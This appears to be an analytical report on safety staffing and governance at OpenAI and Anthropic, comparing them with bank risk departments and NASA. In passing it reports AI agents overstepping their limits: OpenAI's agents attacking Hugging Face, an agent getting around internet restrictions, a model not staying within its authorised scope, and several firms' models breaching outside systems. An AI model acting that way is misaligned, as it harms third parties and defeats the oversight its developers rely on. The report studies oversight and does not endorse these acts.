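Departures by Anthropic's founders could have a more direct effect, because the seven together hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. If the company that holds those votes has fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders lose the votes, according to IBTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The founders include Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who have both served as Responsible Scaling Officer.

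The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, can elect a majority of Anthropic's board, and thezvi expects it to run the company once enough founders have left. He thinks it looks like a good governance body but doubts that it is an "AI safety body". Whether control by the trust would be good for safety depends on who the trustees are at the time.

#### Safety work done by AI

Anthropic also gave investors a reason to trust headcounts less when it wrote that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). According to Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the company increasingly uses its AI system, Claude, to automate evaluations and safety audits. It also reported that daily code volume per engineer in the third quarter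 of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

A safety team of 50 can probably run many more tests now than one that size could in 2024, although more code does not necessarily mean more progress. A company could cut its safety staff and still test its models more thoroughly.

However, the company would have fewer people to decide what a worrying result means and to argue for a delay. Anthropic warned that misaligned behaviour by its models could undermine the research those models carry out, so someone has to check that research. The number of safety staff still matters, but more for their judgement and independence than for how much testing they can do.

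### Unclear job categories

A company can honestly report very different safety headcounts depending on which jobs it includes. A hypothetical developer with 30 alignment researchers, 25 dangerous-capability testers, 60 product-safeguard staff and 45 security staff has 30 safety employees by a narrow definition and 160 by a broad one. If it then loses 14 alignment researchers and hires 30 people to monitor abusive customers, the broad count rises to 176, even though the alignment group has lost almost half its members.

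Critics would probably quote the fall and the company would quote the rise. Both would be right, but readers worried about future systems would care more about the alignment researchers, and those worried about fraud would care more about the safeguard staff. Kokotajlo's narrow definition is useful, even though his numbers are rough, because under a broader one new hires in other kinds of safety work could have hidden the departures.

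Job titles don't reliably show who should be counted as safety staff. Mia Glaese manages both research and safety at OpenAI, and a researcher who trains models to follow instructions may be improving safety and the product at the same time. To help outsiders trust its count, a company could report how many people spend most of their time on each kind of work, using the same definitions every year.

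### Growth that hides a falling share

When a company hires rapidly, its safety team can grow, and so appear to gain importance, while shrinking as a share of the workforce. Anthropic's reported headcount was 940 at the end of 2024 and 5,300 in September 2026. If, hypothetically, 100 of those employees worked on safety at the first date and 300 at the second, the safety staff would have tripled while their share of the workforce fell from 10.6% to 5.7%. To keep the original share, the company would have needed about 564 safety staff.

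A fall in safety staff's share of all employees isn't always a problem. If most of the new employees sell subscriptions or answer customers' questions, they add little to the work of testing models. It is more useful to compare safety staff with the people who build models and products, because those people create the systems that safety staff have to check. If the number of model builders grew from 200 to 1,000 while the safety staff grew from 100 to 300, each safety employee would have to keep up with 3.3 model builders instead of 2.

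The 30 people Kokotajlo counted as working on AGI safety at OpenAI were about 4% of the company's 770 employees in late 2023. The group shrank by 47% in 2024, and its share of OpenAI's staff probably fell by more than that, assuming the company kept growing.

### Departures without arrivals

Reporters write about prominent people who leave, and much less often about junior researchers who join. A safety team might start the year with 100 people, lose 25 and gain 45 through hiring and internal transfers. A news report that a quarter of the team had left and a company statement that the team had grown by 20% would both be correct.

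The bigger team might still be weaker for a while. If the 25 people who left had four years of experience each, the company lost 100 years of experience, and its new staff may need months to learn how its models and committees work. A full record would list departures, hires, and transfers into and out of safety work, with some indication of seniority. Transfers are the easiest to miss. For example, a list of hires would not include the capabilities researchers who, by Zarkesh's account, moved to safety work at Anthropic.

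Goldman contrasted the departures from AGI safety with three recent commercial appointments at OpenAI, including Kevin Weil as chief product officer. She also mentioned that Zico Kolter had joined the board, but did not say how many new safety researchers there were. The contrast fits Kokotajlo's view that OpenAI was turning towards products, but the commercial appointments do not show whether the company was also replacing the researchers it had lost.

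### Senior exits from OpenAI in 2026

Weil left in 2026, as did many of OpenAI's senior staff. By August, Business Insider had counted twelve executive exits, according to The Next Web. Mint later listed ten prominent people who had left, besides David Robinson.

| Area | People in Mint's article | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and ethics | Johannes Heidecke, Chloé Bakalar, Joshua Achiam, David Robinson | 4 |
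| Business and marketing | Denise Dresser, Brad Lightcap, Kate Rouch | 3 |
| Research, technology and hardware | Kevin Weil, Bill Peebles, Srinivas Narayanan, Caitlin Kalinowski | 4 |

Seven of the eleven worked outside safety. The other four include Achiam, although his last job, as chief futurist, was not clearly a safety role. Mint left out the former safety leader Sandhini Agarwal, who would bring the safety total to five of twelve. It also left out Fidji Simo, who stepped down as chief executive of applications because of illness and became a part-time adviser.

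The number of exits outside safety makes it less likely that a dispute about safety explains all the departures. People may have left because of something that affected every department, such as preparing for a listing or exhaustion after years of fast growth. But safety staff could still have left at a higher rate than their colleagues. The list can't be used to compare the rates because it doesn't include the people who stayed.

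Suppose OpenAI had 60 posts of similar seniority. If 10 of them were in safety, the four safety exits among the eleven would be 40% of the safety leaders, compared with 14% of the other leaders (7 of 50), so safety leaders would have been leaving almost three times as fast. If 20 were in safety, the rates would be about the same, at 20% and 17.5%.

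## Studies of risk and safety departments in other industries

AI companies are too few and too new for researchers to measure whether a safety team's position or turnover affects how often things go wrong. Other industries have longer records. Hundreds of banks entered the 2008 financial crisis with differently organised risk departments, many companies have lost a finance chief shortly before or after an accounting scandal, and investigators have examined how NASA treated its safety staff before a fatal accident.

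### Risk departments at banks

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the risk departments of 72 listed US banking groups, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. The score combined six facts, mostly from public filings. Four concerned the chief risk officer, the executive in charge of risk across the bank: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer and among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with financial experience, and whether it met more often than average.

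The main measure of danger was "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. A bank whose pre-crisis risk department score was one standard deviation higher than another's, a fairly ordinary gap, had 10.64% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. From 1995 to 2010, the same gap was associated with a 5.4% to 13.2% reduction, depending on the statistical model. The average bank lost 4.7% on its worst days, so a stronger risk department would have cut that to between 4.1% and 4.4%. That is a worthwhile reduction, but a bank with a strong risk department could still get into serious trouble.

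Ellul and Yerramilli also examined the risk officer's relative pay and the quality of the board committee separately. The lower tail risk during the crisis was associated mainly with the quality of the committee. If the same is true of AI companies, outsiders should give more attention to how often OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee meets, and who sits on it, than to the title of its head of safety.

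These results do not prove that strong risk departments made banks safer. A bank that is already cautious may both take fewer risks and hire a powerful risk officer. Risky banks, on the other hand, may build strong departments because they need them, which would make the departments look less useful than they are.

Ellul and Yerramilli used Russia's 1998 financial crisis to test whether banks match their controls to their risks. If so, the banks that suffered most in the crisis should have strengthened their controls most afterwards. They didn't, and they had weaker risk departments than other banks over the following decade. This suggests that banks have lasting attitudes to risk that shape both their investments and their controls.

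The researchers then compared each bank with itself over time, which removes any permanent difference in attitude, and the link between strong departments and lower risk remained. A bank could still have become more cautious and, as a result, both strengthened its department and taken less risk. To reduce that problem, they predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their controls after 1998. The link also held in this test, but they still thought it was very difficult to separate the effect of the department from the effect of the bank's caution. *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance*, a 2015 review, raised the same difficulty, because a bank's wider governance seems to determine how strong its risk department is.

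### Reporting to the board or the chief executive

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examined whom a bank's chief risk officer reported to, a factor Ellul and Yerramilli included only in an alternative version of their score. From July 2007 to December 2008, banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had share returns about 24 percentage points higher than otherwise similar banks, while those whose officer reported to the chief executive had returns about 28 points lower. These differences are very large, since the banks in this part of the study lost 26% on average.

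These results also rest on very few banks. The study covered 372 banks but had information on reporting lines for only 85 large ones. Seven of those had a risk officer who reported to the board, and six had one who reported to the chief executive. If one of the seven had done 70 points worse, the group's average would have fallen by 10 points. Aebi and colleagues measured governance in 2006, before the crisis, so the crisis cannot have caused the reporting lines. But they acknowledged that they had no valid way to rule out that some other difference between the banks explained the results.

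Simply having the risk officer on the executive board made no significant difference to returns during the crisis. Among the 85 banks, those with a separate risk committee did worse unless the committee met often. Both findings suggest that a bank can have a risk officer or committee that does little.

A change in US law later provided a better test. After the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets had to have a risk committee on their board, and those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer. In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) studied 94 banks. They compared banks that the law forced to change with banks that already complied, and banks just above each threshold with banks just below it. Neither the committees nor the officers reduced risk, and there was weak evidence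 that the officers increased it. Risk fell after the law passed, but apparently for other reasons.

This working paper is better evidence about causation than the two earlier studies, but it answers a narrower question. It looked at whether a bank had the required post, while Ellul and Yerramilli tried to measure how much power came with it. The law required the risk officer to report to both the chief executive and the risk committee, but Balasubramanyan and colleagues could not tell from public documents whether this happened. Banks that appointed someone only because they had to may have given that person little influence. The studies are therefore compatible if a risk officer needs authority, and not just the title, to make a difference.

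Balasubramanyan and colleagues also cite Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, who found that banks took on more risk, as measured by their use of derivatives, after hiring a chief risk officer. They attributed this to "moral licensing", the tendency to feel freer to do something risky after doing something responsible. Creating a safety team at an AI company could similarly be weaker evidence of caution than it looks. If the team is famous, executives might approve a launch more readily because they assume the team would have caught any serious problem.

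### What the timing of an exit means

Finance chiefs are a useful comparison for safety leaders because they are responsible for checking something that other executives want to look good. Their failures are also recorded, because a company that finds its published accounts were wrong has to restate them. Outsiders can then compare the date of the restatement with the dates when executives left.

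An executive's departure can itself cause later failures, even if nobody meant to weaken the company's controls. This is hard to show because finance chiefs often leave while other things are changing. WashU Olin's *Research* (2025) describes a study that avoided most of this problem by looking at finance chiefs who died suddenly, since their deaths had nothing to do with how their companies were run. After these deaths, the likelihood of a financial restatement could double. People who argue about why an AI company lost its head of safety may therefore be neglecting the more practical question of how well anyone did the job while the post was empty.

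An exit can also be an early sign of misconduct that has already happened. *CEO turnover around earnings restatements and fraud* examined companies that restated their accounts between 1996 and 1999. Those whose chief executive left were more likely to face enforcement action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, in later years. But chief executives are often responsible for the fraud, while a risk or safety officer who leaves early may have refused to take part in misconduct. Applying the result to safety staff would therefore require evidence about why they left.

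An exit after misconduct becomes public is much weaker evidence about the person who left, because companies need someone to blame. Andrew Leone and Michelle Liu found in *The Accounting Review* that after an accounting irregularity, the finance chief left about 60% of the time when a founder stayed on as chief executive, and about 30% of the time when the surviving chief executive was not a founder. Co-founders run both OpenAI and Anthropic, so if either company removes a safety leader after an accident, outsiders should not assume that person was at fault.

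Research described by the University of Delaware in 2023 covered fraud cases from 2005 to 2014. In about a third of them, nobody had implicated the finance chief. Those finance chiefs were still more likely to lose their jobs, and they had more trouble finding new ones once the fraud was in the news.

Replacing people after a failure does not necessarily repair the company. *Can Management Turnover Restore the Financial Statement Credibility of Restating Firms?* found that companies that replaced their chief executive or finance chief after restating their accounts were more likely to restate them again, mainly because of mistakes made under the new managers. The companies with the worst problems may also have been the most likely to replace managers, so the new managers may not be entirely to blame. An AI company that announces a new head of safety after an accident should still expect to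 be judged on its later tests.

To interpret a safety leader's exit, a reader needs to know when the problem began, when the company discovered it, and when the person left. Johannes Heidecke's departure from OpenAI, for example, became public before the company discovered the Hugging Face attack, so it was not a punishment for the attack.

### NASA's safety staff

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its left wing during the launch. Engineers asked for images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them.

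The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that NASA's organisation had contributed to the accident as much as the foam strike had. The shuttle programme paid for the safety staff who were supposed to check it, and those staff could not do detailed analyses of their own. NASA's central safety office had no direct authority over them. Safety representatives attended meetings about the foam strike but were largely passive. To object, they would have had to challenge engineers and managers who had more information and controlled their budget.

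After the Challenger disaster in 1986, a commission called for a stronger and more independent safety organisation, and NASA created a new safety office at its headquarters. Seventeen years later, the board investigating the Columbia disaster found that the office still lacked control over the money and people involved in shuttle safety, so creating it had not solved the original problem.

The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements, approve every exception to them, and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. This went further than moving safety staff to another manager, because programme managers would no longer be able to exempt themselves from a requirement.

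NASA first gave this authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to individual specialists. In 2006 a new administrator, Michael Griffin, replaced the system with one that ran through the engineering and safety departments of NASA's field centres, still outside the control of programme managers. That summer, the chief engineer and the head of safety opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because of the risk from foam. Griffin overruled them. They accepted his decision, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely.

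The new arrangement made the safety staff's objection clear and put it on record before the launch, though it did not give them a final veto. Griffin had to accept the risk under his own name. At OpenAI, people outside the company usually don't know whether the Safety Advisory Group objected to a release.

The shuttle's later record says little about whether the reform worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights by 2003, and it lost none in the remaining 22. If the risk had stayed at 2/113 per flight, the probability of 22 safe flights in a row would have been

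(1 − 2/113)^22 ≈ 0.68.

NASA would probably have had no accidents even if safety had not improved. Any real improvement could not be attributed to the technical authority alone, because NASA also redesigned parts of the fuel tank and began inspecting shuttles for damage in orbit.

### Applying the findings to AI companies

AI companies share some of the conditions that caused trouble at banks and NASA. They work to tight deadlines, as the shuttle programme did when it was trying to finish a section of the space station by February 2004. Their worst possible failures are severe but so far rare, so a manager who ignores a warning will usually see nothing bad happen and may become more confident. OpenAI's safety teams also report to an executive responsible for research, which resembles the dependence the Columbia board criticised.

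Outside enforcement is one important difference between finance and AI. Banks need a licence, and supervisors can inspect them and restrict their business. US law requires finance chiefs to personally certify their company's accounts. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened these duties, executives who lost their jobs over restatements had more trouble in the labour market, according to the University of Arkansas' *Chief Financial Officers of Earnings-Restatement Firms Experience Higher Turnover, Study Finds*. A finance chief can therefore cite the law when refusing to sign. A head of safety at an AI company has much less legal support for refusing, and so depends more on the chief executive or the board.

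AI companies also have no settled professional standards. The Columbia board could ask for an authority to control exceptions to the shuttle's technical requirements because those requirements were written down, and the foam had repeatedly broken them. AI developers write their own risk thresholds and can revise them. Aviation and nuclear power, which David Robinson wanted the AI industry to learn from, spent decades agreeing on what counts as a safe design. An independent safety team at an AI company could object to a release, but would find it harder to prove that the release broke a rule.

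Safety research at AI companies can also improve the product. Alignment research may increase sales, whereas a bank's risk officer who stops a trade usually reduces short-term profit. Alignment research also depends on close work with the people training the model. The bank and NASA studies therefore apply best to staff who test for dangerous capabilities or advise on releases, and they give much weaker support for moving alignment researchers into a separate department.

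AI companies also differ from banks in who could be harmed. Ellul and Yerramilli measured losses in share prices, which a bank's owners have a strong interest in avoiding. Many of the people an AI disaster could hurt own no shares in the company that causes it, so shareholders may not demand as much caution as the public would want. If the board's main concern is the share price, a safety department's independence from the chief executive may not be enough.

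Researchers will probably not be able to repeat the bank studies on AI companies for a long time. Suppose there are six leading developers and three of them have a safety head who reports to the board. If one of the six has a disaster, there is a 50% chance it will be one of the three without that reporting line, even if reporting lines make no difference. Near misses and overruled objections would provide many more cases to compare, but companies would have to record them consistently and let outsiders see them.

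## Staffing changes compared with what companies did next

Even without data on many companies, outsiders can roughly check a single staffing change by working out how the company would behave if safety had become less important to it, then seeing whether it behaved that way. The most useful actions to look at are those that require the company to give something up, such as devoting computing power to safety, delaying training, withholding models and giving outsiders access.

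### The 20% computing pledge

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised its work "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. People often shorten this to 20% of OpenAI's computing power, which is a much bigger promise because the original covers only what OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

Suppose that came to 100 units. OpenAI would then have had to give the team 20 units over four years, or five a year if it spread them evenly. If the company used 100 units in the first year and 300 in the second, the team's share would fall from 5% to less than 2%, and OpenAI would still have kept its promise.

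In May 2024, Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to 20%, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and had never made clear whether the computing power would come in equal yearly amounts or mostly near the end. TechCrunch's source said the company often refused the team even a fraction of what it had promised.

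The team lasted about 10 of its planned 48 months. On an even schedule, it would have received about 21% of the promised computing power by then, or roughly 4% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI could therefore have given the team far less than 20% by that point without breaking its promise. The refused requests are better evidence that the company gave the team low priority.

OpenAI refused Superalignment's requests and the team's leaders gave up, as one would expect if the team had lost priority. One would also expect nobody else to have received the rest of the computing power, but that is harder to check because Altman restated the pledge in August 2024 as at least 20% of computing resources for "safety efforts across the entire company" and gave no breakdown. The restated pledge could cover more computing power, but it could also include work such as detecting abusive ChatGPT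 customers, which has little to do with controlling superintelligent systems.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the former governance researcher, gave a similar account of OpenAI's priorities. According to Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, he said he had suggested to Altman in 2023 that the company "pivot to safety" and spend more on safeguards. Altman claimed to agree, Kokotajlo said, but very little changed. This supports Jan Leike's complaint about resources, though it isn't evidence about the pledge. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered the criticism in May 2024 with a long statement. In the passage that appears in Futurism's *Sam Altman Clearly Freaked Out by Reaction to News of OpenAI Silencing*, he promises safety research "targeting different timescales" but doesn't commit a specific amount of computing power to it.

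The refusals could also have resulted from a general shortage of chips, a loss of confidence in the team's methods, or the weaker position of its co-leader Ilya Sutskever after he voted to remove Altman in November 2023. OpenAI's records of other teams' requests would help separate these explanations. If OpenAI refused 60% of Superalignment's requests and 50% of everyone else's, the shortage would explain most of the refusals. If it refused only 10% of everyone else's, the team probably had low priority.

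The refusals came before the resignations, so nobody could have used the resignations to predict the refusals. Someone who followed only staffing news in early 2024 would probably have thought the team was doing well.

### OpenAI from July to November 2026

The events of 2026 look more promising as a test, because two changes that worried critics came before several months of well-documented decisions.

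| Date in 2026 | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July | News emerges that OpenAI has merged the reporting lines of safety and research | Staffing |
| 11–20 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face; the company discovers their role on 20 July | Incident |
| End of July | OpenAI splits up its Preparedness team, according to the Financial Times; OpenAI later denies disbanding it | Staffing, disputed |
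| 7 August | OpenAI says it has paused internal work on its Astra model that does not meet stronger controls | Conduct |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training and says its largest planned run remains on hold | Conduct |
| 12 September | Altman promises outside evaluators "employee-like access" | Promise |
| By 25 September | OpenAI announces a wider pause for its most capable models | Conduct |
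| 28 September | News emerges that OpenAI has shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Conduct |
| 1 October | OpenAI explains its dismissal of three safety researchers | Staffing |
| By November | OpenAI requires a safety case before a model moves into internal use, and another before its release | Policy |
| 16 November | OpenAI announces four embedded assessors | Conduct |

After the July changes, OpenAI delayed more models and spent more on safeguards, which suggests that safety had not become less important to the company. In August, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for models it was preparing to release. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it had kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

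The September pause was broader, with OpenAI saying it would stop all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. Press Trust of India reported that an agent had got around limits on its internet access during a training run. The Associated Press instead connected the pause to incidents earlier in the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

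GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed. OpenAI researchers had voiced the concerns, according to KTVU. This is some evidence for the company's case for integration, because researchers raised a problem before release and executives acted on it. It isn't known whether those researchers worked under Mia Glaese, or whether the old structure would have led to the same decision.

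OpenAI also used more computing power to supervise its models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* described the roughly 20% overhead for monitoring as a fifth of a computing cluster. If the overhead is measured against the original work, monitoring takes one sixth of the total, because 20 units of monitoring on top of 100 units of training make 120. Either share is large, which counts against the view that OpenAI cares less about safety.

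The Hugging Face attack is an obvious alternative explanation for the pauses. OpenAI discovered it soon after the merger, and every pause in the table came later, so nobody saw how the merged organisation behaved in normal months. A company that had downgraded safety in early July might still have stopped training in August because another public incident would have been so damaging.

OpenAI's written policy may also have called for a pause, whatever its staff thought. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, Nolan (2026) cited experts who believed the agents might have crossed a limit in the company's rules. The article appeared on 25 July, about two weeks before OpenAI said it had paused part of its work on Astra. An independent head of safety might have got a faster decision, but outsiders do not know who asked for a pause or when.

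### The embedded assessors

OpenAI's promise of outside access is easier to judge, because Altman described what evaluators would get and the assessors later published their terms. He made the promise in response to a similar one from Anthropic. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study or test AI models.

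| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects which employees they can interview |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; the scope of a second assessment still needs agreement |
| Transluce | Review the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models; OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
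| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

OpenAI has not given these assessors the same access as an employee. The clearest evidence is Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which describes the organisation's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce has an interest in the programme's success, so it had little reason to understate its access.

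Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. She said interviews help evaluators "find your blind spots". An assessor who can see only the documents OpenAI selected may not know which others to request.

The Mother Jones article *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, and it approves the members of some of the teams. Mother Jones disclosed that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the assessors' own announcements support these points.

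Two of the safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed that autumn were also critical. Tomek Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly, according to HeadTopics. In a post that thezvi reproduced, Mikita Balesni wrote that he saw auditors negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI. He said he asked colleagues why the auditors needed to negotiate at all after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

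OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and get a formal statement about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

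OpenAI is right that this gives outsiders more time and access than they had before. Mother Jones reports that three researchers spent six days on site after the Hugging Face attack, or 18 person-days. Six people from Apollo working full time for four months would put in about 500 person-days. They can also examine stages of training that earlier outside testers, who often received only the finished model, could not see.

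Apollo had asked for more access than it accepted. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, published in September 2026, argued that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, because tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. Apollo then accepted "scoped rules of access" in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), along with the right to explain publicly how those rules limited its work. An assessor may reasonably accept limited access now to get more later, but doing so gives OpenAI less reason to offer more.

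The limits on publication may matter as much as the limits on access. Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about that model. Transluce will send an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee and can take disputes there. The programme may therefore be more useful to Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who sit on the committee, than to the public.

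Thezvi also pointed out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considered an embedded evaluator's main job. A planned second assessment by Transluce would partly address this by looking at how test results affect release decisions. OpenAI and Transluce intend to start it in early 2027 and run it for about eight weeks, with broader access.

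OpenAI was therefore willing to delay its own models but gave outsiders less access than Altman had promised. Fear of leaks, or a belief that the company can handle the risks itself, explains this combination better than a loss of interest in safety does. Critics who worry about independence have a reason to object even if OpenAI's safety work improved over the same months.

### Anthropic's policy, transfers and delay

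Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. Anyone who took the change as a sign that safety was becoming a lower priority would have expected fewer pauses.

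At the end of August, Anthropic said that it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It had recently disclosed that its own models had breached outside organisations during tests, so the pause was mainly a response to those breaches.

In the same month, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some of them may not have joined a safety function, since reliability engineers mostly keep the service running. But they all stopped building products that could have earned money, so the transfer was a fairly costly sign that Anthropic's priorities had changed.

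On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that Anthropic wanted better protection for its model weights and better alignment, in a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). He denied that an incident, or a credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend the delay if safety progress is unsatisfactory in January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

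Anthropic was also transferring more than 100 employees, including senior team leaders, to safety work, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*. It had already transferred dozens of other technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. If none of the 100 were among the product engineers who moved in August, those two groups totaled at least 250 people, or nearly 5% of the 5,300 employees the company had in September.

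Some coverage made the delay sound bigger. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report carried by Scripps News, said Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. The other reports describe a delay in training, and the CNN report also says the company had continued to release models in recent months. It mentions a more specific restriction, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a newly trained model in research on future ones.

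Amodei called the six-week delay substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the delay is short compared with Anthropic's own rate of progress. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all improvement stopped for six weeks and then continued at that rate, Anthropic would make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as at the earlier pace (2 × 46/52). Improvement won't stop completely, since the company can keep working on its existing models.

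Anthropic had also delayed a model while its old policy was in force. In February 2025, safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make biological weapons. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays Bloomberg, he postponed the release despite pressure from competitors and a funding round about to close. After almost a week of tests, the team found the model less dangerous than feared, and Anthropic released it.

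Anthropic therefore delayed one model's release by about a week when it had a pledge to pause, and another model's training by at least six weeks when it had no such pledge. The pledge may still have mattered, because it set a minimum response to particular dangers, and Amodei did not describe the November delay as a response to any of them. A company that wants to pause can do so without a pledge, so the effect of removing it would be clearest if Anthropic had inadequate safeguards, a rival close behind and a strong wish to continue.

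### Whether staffing or policy text was the better guide

To compare the two fairly, a reader should use only what was public before the company acted.

| Case | Staffing news suggested | Policy text suggested | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023–2024 | Higher priority: a new team with senior leaders | Higher priority: the 20% pledge | Refused many of the team's requests, according to people familiar with it |
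| OpenAI, 2026 | Lower priority: the merger and the reported split | Stronger safeguards for a model with critical capabilities | Paused training and shelved a model |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Higher priority: 150 engineers moved | Lower priority: the dropped pledge | Delayed training |

By this count, staffing news and policy text each correctly predicted what the company did next in one of three cases. Random guessing would do at least that well 87.5% of the time, so neither seems to be a good predictor.

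The results also depend on debatable choices. If the table counted the assessors' access as OpenAI's conduct in 2026, staffing news would look like a better predictor. Someone who thought that integration strengthens safety would have predicted the pauses from the same merger. Zarkesh, the former Anthropic employee who cited the dropped pledge as a sign of competitive pressure, also credited the company with the training delay.

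The way a commitment is written probably affects whether a company keeps it. OpenAI's pledge of computing power had no yearly schedule and no outside check, so the company's leaders could postpone it without clearly breaking it. Its Preparedness Framework requires a response when a model reaches a given level of capability, which is easier to compare with what the company did. One success is weak evidence that such rules work, especially since OpenAI's own executives decide whether a model has reached that level.

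### Incidents, governments, investors and rivals

Public incidents are the biggest problem for these comparisons. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems between July and September 2026. After that, careful and careless companies alike had good reasons to tighten their controls.

An invented example shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose a company that gives safety a high priority has a 90% chance of pausing after a public incident, and one that does not has a 70% chance. A reader who starts out thinking it 50% likely that a company gives safety a high priority should raise that only to 56% after seeing it pause. If the chances of pausing without an incident are 30% and 5%, a pause without an incident should raise it to 86%. Anthropic's November delay could be the stronger kind of evidence, since Amodei said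 no incident had prompted it, but the whole industry was still reacting to the summer's events at the time.

Government pressure also increased. California sued OpenAI the same week the company announced its assessors, and OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro. The accord is voluntary, but a company that had just signed it would look bad if it did nothing. OpenAI was also asking Congress for mandatory safety requirements and supporting California bills on independent assessments and standards for AI auditors. A working programme could help it influence those rules.

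Share offerings are harder to interpret because they can encourage both speed and caution, since investors want new products but also fear lawsuits and disasters. According to The Next Web, OpenAI presented the reported Preparedness split as streamlining before a listing, so the reason could have been cost or simplicity rather than a lower priority for safety. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after its shares began trading, when it had already raised $81 billion, but it may have decided on the delay earlier.

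Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement. This counts against the idea that investors punish any delay, but they may have been reacting to something else.

A company also loses less by pausing if its closest competitor has already paused, so Anthropic may have found a delay easier after OpenAI's troubles in September. Altman made his promise on access after Anthropic had made one, and might not have made it otherwise. If companies copy each other, their decisions aren't independent cases.

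### What a fair test would need

A fair test requires forecasters to record their predictions before anyone knows what the company will do. Otherwise critics and supporters can both interpret whatever the company does as support for their view. A critic, for example, can explain a pause as public relations and a launch as negligence. Each prediction should have a date, a probability and a rule for deciding whether it came true.

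The autumn's promises provide several suitable questions:

- Will Transluce begin its second assessment of OpenAI by the end of March 2027, with access to more models than in the pilot?
- Will OpenAI and METR agree on the scope of the second METR assessment by the same date?
- Will Apollo report that OpenAI refused to confirm something its team had learned from an employee?
- Will Anthropic say which safety standards its next model met before pretraining began?

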